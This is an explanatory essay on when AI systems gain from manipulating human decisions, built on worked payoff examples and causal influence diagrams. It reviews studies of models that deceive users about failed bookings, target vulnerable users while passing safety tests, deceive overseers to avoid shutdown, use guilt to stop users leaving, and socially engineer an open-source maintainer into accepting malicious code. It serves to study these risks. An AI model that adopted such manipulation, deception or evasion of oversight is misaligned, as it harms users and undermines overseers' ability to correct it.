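# When Advanced AI Systems Have Instrumental Incentives to Manipulate Human Decisions

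## What is an instrumental incentive to manipulate?

An AI system has an instrumental incentive to manipulate people when changing their decisions would help it reach some other goal. AI safety researchers study this incentive because it can arise without malice and without a developer asking for manipulation. It can arise wherever a system's results depend on what someone chooses.

Suppose a company sells a budgeting assistant for £10 a month and trains it on a score that goes up whenever a user renews. A user, Maria, asks it whether the subscription is worth keeping. The assistant could show her the two duplicate charges it has caught since spring and add that her bank's free app would probably have caught one of them. That would be rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by giving true and relevant reasons that she can inspect and reject. Or it could bring up how many people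 slide back into debt after they cancel, having worked out from earlier chats that debt frightens her. That would be manipulation, which means influencing her beliefs, feelings or choices by means that bypass or subvert her reasoning, usually covertly. If it told her that the price would double tomorrow, knowing that it would not, it would be deceiving her, which means causing a false belief on purpose. If it locked away her tax records until she paid, it would be coercing her, because her reasoning would still work but she would have only one acceptable option.

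Deception is only one way to manipulate people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a manipulator can say only true things. For example, telling someone about real, recent plane crashes may be enough to stop them from flying.

The assistant is scored on renewals, however it gets them, and honest reasons may be enough to win them. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that people are easiest to persuade of something when it is in their interests, because true evidence then supports the persuader's case. If the assistant really is worth £10 a month to Maria, manipulation adds little. The incentive to manipulate her, rather than merely influence her, grows as the true reasons get weaker, or as tricks become easier or more reliable than argument.

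### Disputed borders

Philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and all of them have ordinary counterexamples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a teenager nagging for a new phone is not manipulating anyone, since the parent knows exactly what is going on. If any non-rational influence counts, so do graphic warnings about smoking. Defining manipulation as trickery excludes peer pressure, and defining it as pressure excludes lies that put no pressure on the listener. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that manipulation cannot be defined by a list of necessary and sufficient conditions.

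The line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to draw for language models. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, doubt that it is always clear, and give the selective use of facts as their example. If Maria's assistant had listed the duplicate charges but not mentioned the free app, some readers would call that manipulation and others sales.

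The meaning of "persuasion" also varies. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses it only for giving people reasons they can inspect, while *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses it loosely for a family of abilities that explicitly includes deception. A finding that a model is "persuasive" may therefore be about honest argument, lying, or an unseparated mixture of the two. The definition used for Maria's case follows the view that manipulation works against reason. It says only "usually covertly" because some manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips, is done openly.

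### Means and ends

The word "instrumental" comes from an old distinction between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise. The first desire is intrinsic and the second is instrumental. People form instrumental desires by working out that one thing would make another more likely. A rational person wants the means more strongly the more she wants the end and the more useful the means appears. Her desire for the means should also vanish when it stops being useful, as when someone who wanted a bus ticket is offered a lift.

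Whether a language model wants anything is a hard question, but the idea of an incentive can do without an answer. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training. Maria's choice lies on the path between what the assistant writes and the score it gets, and that is enough. (Researchers draw such paths as causal influence diagrams, graphs of an agent's decisions, the events they affect and the agent's utility.)

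The same structure can appear when a system pursues an assigned task. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case from AISI's own testing in the summer of 2026. A model trying to solve a cyber security challenge went outside the scope of its task and used social engineering to try to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Although the challenge had nothing to do with the maintainer's opinions, getting the maintainer to agree was a step toward solving it.

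AI systems can manipulate people without an instrumental incentive to do so. Language models learn from novels, forums and sales copy, which are full of guilt trips and flattery, and Carroll and colleagues note that a model may reproduce these by imitation. A budgeting assistant that had learned to do this might frighten Maria about debt even if her renewal did not raise its score. This matters for predicting when manipulation will stop, because imitated manipulation can continue after it is no longer useful to the system.

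### Incentive, intent, ability and behaviour

People who worry about manipulative AI and people who dismiss the worry often confuse four claims: that a system has an incentive to manipulate, that it intends to, that it can, and that it does. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They stress that a system with an incentive to manipulate won't necessarily do so. It may have had too little training or data, or been too weak, to find the behaviour that would be rewarded. It may also have settled on another strategy that works well enough.

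They use "intent" to mean that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness or moral status. One proposed test asks whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose the company tells the assistant that renewals are now automatic, so nothing it writes to Maria can affect them. If the assistant stops mentioning debt, it was probably mentioning it to get renewals. If it continues, imitation is the more likely explanation. The test is difficult to run because we can't easily inspect a model's picture of the world, and Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent.

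Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation considers an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whichever ones hold users longest. The algorithm could easily end up with features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers reply that manipulation needs no intent, and others that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when it is exerted without concern for whether it shows people real reasons. Klenk's view fits AI systems best, because a system scored on renewals gets the same score whether or not it showed Maria real reasons to renew.

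*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model used manipulative cues (propensity) did not consistently predict how much it changed participants' beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). The paper reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the covert goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive.

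That design has two limits. Its efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including those that honest arguments produced. The researchers also supplied the covert goal in both conditions, so the results are evidence of what a model does once it has a reason to steer someone, but not of how often models come to have such a reason.

The four claims are separate, but whether one holds can depend on another. A system that can barely affect people has little to gain from trying, as Carroll and colleagues observe, while one that can influence them easily will often have an incentive to do so. Better persuasive ability can therefore create an incentive that wasn't there before.

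### Covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues use "covertness" to mean the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. Nagging is a problem for this scheme, since a weary parent who gives in to a teenager has neither meaningfully assented nor run out of options.

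A manipulative system may hide its technique or its aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) includes both in its definition, which is covert steering towards an objective that the user does not know about. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's stated intent, such as helping or informing, from its hidden intent, such as upselling or retaining a customer. In its example, a user tells a chatbot that he feels alone. A system with a hidden incentive to keep him dependent might reply, with apparent kindness, that it is the one place he can always come to.

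People are not good at noticing manipulation, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 participants consult AI advisors about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisors had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, such as, in the financial scenarios, a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants' preferences moved towards the worse options. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two advisors with hidden objectives helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

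Harm is the hardest axis to pin down, because one has to say what the person would have been like without the influence. People change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it did not change what students believe. Akbulut and colleagues address this by separating process harm from outcome harm. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate. Whether it also causes outcome harm depends on whether it works and whether the result is bad for that person. On this approach, the assistant that frightens Maria into renewing her subscription has manipulated her even if it turns out to be good value. Some legal definitions are stricter and require significant harm or the likelihood of it.

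### What "advanced" means

A recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, as Carroll and colleagues remark, but one that optimises over many steps could try. Longer plans give a system more room to manipulate people, and also more room to do without them altogether. Because of this second effect, "advanced" here means able to carry out long plans across many domains without human help, and a high exam score is little evidence of that ability.

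Suppose a system could do its task better with more computing power. At the "before" end of the range, it can get more only if an engineer approves the request, so it has an incentive to influence the engineer's decision. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the classic fear about this stage, that a system still unable to do things in the world by itself might talk people into doing them for it. At the "after" end, the system could obtain the computing power and keep it running whatever the engineer thought. No single date separates the two, because a system may be able to work alone for days on software and still need somebody to sign a lease or replace a failed power supply.

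One partial measure of AI capability is the "time horizon", which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains as rating a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. At the start of 2026, the leading model could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours. Its successor, released less than three months later, had an estimated horizon of around twelve hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research had grown and become harder to measure.

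The systems of December 2026 fall between the two ends, and are much further along in work that a computer can check than in work that requires judgment. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than earlier models on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

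A human choice is decisive for an AI system if it changes how well the system's goal is met. The central argument about manipulation is that a system gains from manipulating people only while its goal depends on such choices, so the incentive should weaken as the system becomes able to get the same results without them.

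## When does an AI system gain from changing a human decision?

An AI system gains from manipulating a person only if four things are true at once: her choice affects the system's goal, she might not otherwise choose what serves that goal, the system can change her choice, and manipulation serves the goal better than the alternatives, even after accounting for its downsides.

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to plan its expansion, and the agent needs a planning officer to approve a new depot. Approval is worth 10 to the agent. Refusal is worth 2, because the company can keep using its old depot. If the agent makes an honest case, using the traffic survey and noise measurements, the officer approves 40% of the time. The agent could instead play on her fear of blame. It has found an old news story blaming her for a stalled project, and it could keep hinting that the papers are about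 to blame her again. She would then approve 70% of the time, but there is a 20% risk that someone would expose the agent, which would reduce its payoff by 5.

The honest case has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 for the agent. Manipulating her has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, so the agent gains 1.4 by doing it. Manipulation raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, and approval is worth 8 more than refusal. This adds 2.4, which exceeds the expected loss of 1 from exposure.

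### Where each condition fails

Now suppose the agent finds an empty warehouse that needs no planning permission and would work as well as the depot. Refusal is then worth 10 too, so making an honest case is worth 10 whatever the officer decides. Manipulation is worth 9, because it adds a risk and gains the agent nothing. Even a less suitable warehouse can remove the incentive to manipulate. With the other figures unchanged, manipulation is worth less than honesty once refusal is worth more than about 6.7. This effect of a fallback matters for what happens when AI systems can act without people.

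If the officer is certain to approve anyway, manipulation only adds risk. If the honest case would succeed 95% of the time and manipulation 99%, the extra four percentage points are worth 0.32, well below the expected loss from exposure.

The agent may also be unable to influence her decision. She might apply a fixed checklist, or a colleague might have warned her about the hints. If she still approves only 40% of the time, manipulation is worth 4.2 and the honest case is worth 5.2.

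Finally, honesty may work nearly as well as manipulation. If the honest case succeeds 65% of the time, it is worth 7.2, compared with 6.6 for manipulation. The officer's decision still matters as much as before, and she may well refuse. The hints would still win more approvals than the survey, but not enough to justify the risk of exposure. If the chance of exposure fell from 20% to below 8%, manipulation would again be the better option.

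| Version of the example | Honest case | Manipulation | Gain from manipulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5.2 | 6.6 | +1.4 |
| Refusal is also worth 10 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| The officer is certain to approve | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| The hints do not move her | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1 |
| Honesty succeeds 65% of the time | 7.2 | 6.6 | −0.6 |

An agent has reason to manipulate only if manipulation would serve its goal better than every alternative, and the alternatives include more than honest argument. Kamenica (2019) lists three broad ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, for example with payments or threats; making an action easier; and giving them information. The agent could offer to pay for a noise barrier, or it could do the officer's paperwork.

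In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that people's power to override an AI system is a constant threat to an agent that treats its goal as settled. The agent would therefore benefit from making people less likely to use that power, almost whatever its goal is. This benefit creates an incentive only if the agent would gain more than it lost by taking some available action. Otherwise, Clark calls it a regret. Whether the agent removes the people, complies with them, makes itself indispensable or influences them depends on how the gains and losses of each option compare.

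Clark adds that the gain from manipulation becomes a loss for an agent that is unsure of its own objective, because people's objections may then be worth hearing. The depot example leaves this out by assuming that approval is worth 10 however the agent got it. Suppose instead that the officer tends to refuse sites for good reasons, such as flooding, and that the approvals the agent could win only by manipulation are worth 4 on average. Manipulation is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 4.8, less than the 5.2 from honesty, so an agent that took her judgment seriously would serve its own interests better by not manipulating her.

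### Reading incentives off a diagram

These calculations need probabilities that nobody has for a real system, but drawing a causal influence diagram requires only a view of what causes what. Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a system trained towards some objective will do.

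To draw one for the depot, start with a rectangle for the agent's decision, which is what to tell the officer. Add a circle for each relevant event that the agent doesn't directly decide: the officer's opinion of the depot, her decision, and whether anyone exposes the agent. Add a diamond for the agent's utility. Then draw an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. Arrows into the rectangle are a special case, since they mark what the agent knows when it decides, such as the old news story. No arrow may leave the diamond, and the arrows may not form a loop. The main route through the finished diagram is:

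what the agent tells the officer → her opinion of the depot → her decision → the agent's utility

A separate route runs from what the agent tells her, through exposure, to its utility.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that variable, to the agent's utility. "Allows" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. Without such a chain, no set of numbers can produce the incentive, but a chain doesn't guarantee it.

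The definition behind this theorem compares two cases. In the first, the agent follows an optimal policy. In the second, hypothetical case, one variable takes the value it would have had under a different action, while the agent's actual action keeps all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if its expected utility differs between the two cases for every optimal policy.

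With the original depot figures, the best policy is manipulation, worth 6.6. If the officer instead made the decisions she would have made after an honest case, with the risk of exposure unchanged, the value of that policy would fall to 4.2. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her decision. With the warehouse available, the best policy is honesty, which is worth 10 whatever the officer decides, because there is no longer an arrow from her decision to the agent's utility.

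When honesty succeeds 65% of the time, the agent's best policy is to make the honest case, which is worth 7.2. If the officer instead made the decisions she would have made under manipulation, but without the risk of exposure, the value would rise to 7.6. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her decision, even though manipulating her would be worse than making the honest case. The criterion does not distinguish honest argument from manipulation because both follow the same arrows. The path is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of incentive to manipulate.

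An agent can gain from changing a variable only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the variable and from there to the agent's utility. If no arrows lead from the decision to the variable, a different action would leave the variable unchanged, and if none lead from the variable to the utility, changing the variable would leave the utility unchanged. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, shows that such a gain is possible in any diagram that has this path by building a simple case. The agent chooses 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies that choice, and the utility equals the copied value. The agent's best choice is 1, and replacing any variable on the path with 0 lowers its utility to 0.

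Under this criterion, controlling a variable must help the agent, and the agent must be able to control it. Everitt and colleagues separate these conditions with the example of a recommender system that chooses posts to get clicks. A user's earlier opinions affect what he clicks on, so controlling them would be useful, but no post can change what he used to think. His opinions after reading the posts lie on a path from the system's decision to its utility. The system may therefore have an incentive to change them in ways that get more clicks, for instance by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

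A diagram doesn't show whether the planning officer would have approved anyway, or whether manipulation is worth the risk, because both depend on quantities it omits. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. They also note that using the diagrams requires already knowing the causal relationships, and that the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

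Even when no path leads from a variable to the system's utility, the system can still cause harm by accident. Carey defines a broader "impact incentive" that includes such side effects. It is possible whenever the agent's decision leads to both the variable and the utility, even if the variable has no effect on the utility. For example, a recommender might show someone persuasive political videos because he would have clicked on them anyway. His politics might change as a result, even if that change doesn't lead to more clicks.

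The answer can also depend on where someone draws the boundary of the agent in a diagram. Carey discusses a system that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, the future state of the world lies on the path to its utility. If it treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, the future state becomes a side effect. The physical system is the same in both diagrams, and any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to its objective. A company could draw its product the second way and honestly report that it had found no incentive. I would trust such a finding only with an argument that the diagram puts the boundary in the right place.

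Real systems also make many decisions. Carey's example is a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. If the agent sets the first digit to 9, it has an incentive to control the second, but if it sets the first to 8, the second no longer matters. Human approvals can work the same way. If the depot also needs a fire inspector's signature and he is certain to refuse, the agent gains nothing from the planning officer's approval and so has no incentive to manipulate her.

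The incentives described so far depend on the world as it is, but intent, in Carey's account, depends on how the agent represents the world. If a committee makes the decision but the agent models the officer as making it, the agent may intend to influence her and gain nothing if it succeeds. An agent may also overlook an incentive that exists. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats an incentive that does not enter an agent's decision problem as having no effect on its behaviour.

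 The test in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) is whether installing an incentive in a running system changes what the system does.

### Deception between agents

The analysis so far has treated the planning officer as just another event in the agent's environment, but she has goals of her own and will react to what she thinks the agent is doing. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams allow for this by giving each player its own decisions and utility. Researchers have since used models derived from these diagrams to define what it means for an AI system to be honest, deceptive or manipulative, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026).

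*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive. Its main example is a shutdown game. An AI system is aligned or unaligned with equal probability, and only the system knows which. The system chooses whether to help people, and the human sees this choice and decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 1 point for acting in character (helping if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and loses 1 for acting out of character. It also gets 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if she shuts it down. The human gets 1 for leaving on an aligned system or shutting down an unaligned one, and loses 1 otherwise.

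If the human shuts down any system that doesn't help, an unaligned system gets 1 − 10 = −9 by not helping and −1 + 10 = 9 by pretending to be aligned. It therefore helps, as an aligned system would, and the human can't tell from their behavior which systems are aligned. She leaves every system on and averages 0, whereas she would average 1 if she knew which were aligned.

Ward and colleagues identify deception here by asking what would happen if the human could see whether the system was aligned. The system's behaviour would then not influence her decision, so its influence depends on her being unable to see this. She would also decide differently, shutting down every unaligned system. Together, these two facts mean that the system has an incentive to deceive her. It follows that no one has an incentive to signal something, truly or falsely, to a person who already observes it. Ward and colleagues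 also prove that if the system affects the human's payoff only through her decision, she does best when it is truthful.

The example depends on the human starting with even odds that the system is aligned. If aligned and unaligned systems both help, her estimate doesn't change, and at 50% she loses nothing by leaving the system on. If she thought the system even slightly more likely to be unaligned than aligned, she would shut it down however helpful it had been. Deception can change a person's decision only if that person is already close enough to changing it.

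Because the definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, it is easier to apply to software, but it also covers more than causing a false belief on purpose. In another of the paper's examples, a system scores points for predicting a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The human has to guess whether the diamond is still in its vault. Under the definition, the system has an incentive to deceive her, even though her guess doesn't affect its score. Ward and colleagues suggest calling deception intentional when it comes from a control incentive and unintentional when it is a side effect. The path criterion covers only the intentional kind.

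### When a sender gains by influencing a receiver

Ward and colleagues' last example shows that an AI system with the same goal may share or withhold information, depending on what the person would do without it. An AI system in a nuclear command centre scores well if nobody launches a missile. It can pass on or block an intelligence report that it has not read. The commander wants to launch only if an attack is coming. If she already thinks that an attack is more likely than not, she will launch unless she learns otherwise, so the system does best by passing on the report. If she thinks that an attack is unlikely, she will not launch without the report, so the system does best by blocking it.

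*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a general economic account of when one party gains from influencing another's decision. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and convict only the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect.

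The prosecutor can do better by designing an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, he reports every result truthfully, and she reasons perfectly. Even so, she is right in only 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

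Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains from persuasion whenever the receiver would not already do what the sender prefers and a small change in her beliefs would not change her action. The prosecutor loses nothing from results that clear people, because the judge would have acquitted them anyway. With these payoffs, his best investigation convicts twice as many defendants as are guilty, so he gets 20% convicted if 10% are guilty and 98% if 49% are guilty. His gain is largest just below 50% and drops to zero at 50%, where the judge convicts everyone without an investigation.

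It is debatable whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. His influence looks like rational persuasion because she can inspect his evidence and allow for his motives, but he has chosen what she sees. The case for calling it manipulation would be much stronger if he hid how he had designed the investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models in which people can withhold information but not lie, and models in which the sender can say anything. The second kind follows Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which found that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can communicate only the broad range in which the truth lies, and that communication can be more informative when their interests are closer.

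Suppose the planning officer has to cap the number of lorries that use the depot each night. The road can safely take anywhere from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and only the agent knows the true number. She wants the cap to match that number, while the agent scores best if the cap is 10 higher. If she believed exact figures, the agent would add 10 to each, so she would learn to ignore them. But she can believe a report that the number is above or below 30. She would set the cap at 65 if told it was above and 15 if told it was below, and the agent would have no reason to mislead her. At a true figure of 30, its ideal cap is 40, halfway between the two, so it prefers 65 when the figure is higher and 15 when it is lower. If the agent scored best with a cap 25 or more above the safe number, she could not believe anything it told her.

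An officer who knows the agent's goal can protect herself from its exaggeration, but she loses useful detail. This is one reason for a manipulator to hide its goal. Bringing the two sides' preferences closer does not help in every model. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that it can reduce how much the receiver learns when the sender controls what evidence exists.

Both theories assume a receiver who reasons well, so they leave out the methods that distinguish manipulation from other influence. When Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether the prosecutor model could help people learn from persuasive AI, Eric Neyman replied that the bigger challenge was getting an AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes. Charlie Steiner added that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update her beliefs rationally. The model is better read as a lower bound on what a sender can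 gain, because a sender can gain from influencing a rational person without lying, and one who can also lie or frighten her has more options.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, applied the theory to training. They had one language model send another a message about a disputed claim, and rewarded the first for how far the message moved the second from the position it would otherwise have held. The first model therefore gained by changing the second's position. With reinforcement learning, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, became about as persuasive as much larger ones. However, the receivers were language models, not people. Cheng and You had 45 people check whether the receivers changed their positions in reasonable ways, which is useful but tells us little about how far the same messages would have moved a person.

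### When a good deal beats manipulation

If people are easiest to persuade of what is in their interests, as Binder argues, manipulation will often work less well than the alternatives. A capable AI could look for actions that benefit both itself and the person it wants to persuade. Binder compares this to a financial market maker, who profits by arranging trades that buyers and sellers both want. One example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades, persuaded senators to swap assignments so that they got committees they valued more, and gained influence each time. This worked even though many senators disliked and distrusted him.

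In the depot example, suppose the agent offers to build a noise barrier. This lowers the value of approval from 10 to 9, but the officer now approves an honest application 80% of the time. The deal is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, more than the 6.6 from manipulation. It also leaves less to gain from adding manipulation, because the officer is already likely to approve. If the hints raised her chance of approving from 80% to 90%, the agent would gain 0.7 but still face an expected loss of 1.

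In Kamenica's terms, Johnson's trades would mostly count as changing incentives rather than giving information, because they changed what senators would get for their votes. Binder also mentions that Johnson cajoled and harassed senators, so the case shows how much a persuader can achieve with deals, but not that deals make pressure unnecessary.

The argument is weakest where the person's interests and the system's goal are opposed. An accurate description of the system's plans can't win over an overseer who would shut it down if she understood them. The system might find something else to offer her, perhaps by bringing in a third party as Johnson did, but if it can't, it has fewer alternatives to manipulation. Greater ability could make manipulation more or less likely, since a system that is better at finding deals may also be better at frightening people without getting caught.

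Honest persuasion can also be unsafe. Binder warns that an AI could use the proceeds of each deal to gain information and access, which would help it find more deals. Everyone who dealt with the AI might benefit and still wish it had less power. But anyone who refused a deal would give up its benefits and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting theirs.

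## Does manipulation pay only if outcomes depend on human decisions?

The delivery company's agent had nothing to gain by frightening the planning officer once it had found a warehouse that needed no planning permission. This suggests that manipulation is useful only if outcomes depend on human decisions, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an outcome.

On a broad reading, an outcome is anything that the system's goal refers to, such as a new depot, a five-star rating or a user's good mood. The claim is then close to a truism, because changing a person can't help the system if nothing about that person affects how well it does. The path criterion for causal influence diagrams is a formal version of this. The claim is useful because it prompts people to ask what a system's score measures, but it rules out very little, since most products that people use are scored partly on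 people's reactions.

On a narrow reading, an outcome is an event in the world that people decide, such as whether a depot opens or whether an engineer shuts a system down. Read this way, the claim that manipulation is useful only if outcomes depend on human decisions could be false. If it is true, a system that could open depots and keep itself running without anyone's agreement would have no reason to manipulate anyone.

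### When the reaction is the goal

Approval-trained systems are the clearest exception to the narrow reading. Their developers train them to get good ratings, engagement or other favourable reactions from people. Suppose a chatbot trained this way tries to book a flight for a user and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure or repair the tool, so none of her decisions will get her on the plane. But she is about to rate the chatbot, and will rate it more highly if it tells her the booking went through.

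*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) created this situation and three others. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and did not tell it to deceive or manipulate anyone. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the bottom sixteenth.

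Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and the model learned to give it. It praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, and advised her on keeping track of the inventory. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and to agree with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views.

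Most real users probably would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users respond badly to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with the other 98%. It could tell them apart because background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

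In another version with less revealing notes, half the users were vulnerable and the only clue was their favourite colour. The model learned to target people who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In a version with no clues before the conversation began, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

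Targeting also made the problem harder to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

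Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in one setting users who took harmful advice always enjoyed the result. The experiment therefore can't show how often approval training produces manipulation in practice, but it does show that a rating can be enough to produce manipulation when the user's decision affects nothing else. This is consistent with the broad reading, because the rating was the outcome that training rewarded.

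Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The sales result fits the narrow reading, since customers decide whether to buy, but the social media result only requires users to decide whether to react.

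### Ratings from real users

Companies have also trained models on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies got one. Meta built a model to predict which replies would, then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on those predictions. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the greatest weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

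The chatbot changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but it also started saying goodbye too much. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason. This shows how closely behaviour can follow the particular reaction a company rewards, though it is hardly manipulation, since a needless goodbye doesn't get around anyone's reasoning.

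Companion apps earn money when people stay, so they have a reason to discourage goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells on popular apps and found manipulative replies to 37% of them. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something interesting, such as a selfie the companion had just taken. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, driven by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

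The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, so they may not benefit the companies in the long run. The study doesn't establish where the tactics came from. The apps could have learned them from engagement data, copied them from fiction or followed a designer's instructions, so the study is better evidence of the companies' incentives than of any goals the models had learned.

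OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 is closer to the experiment with simulated users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Its training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in small trials liked it, so OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

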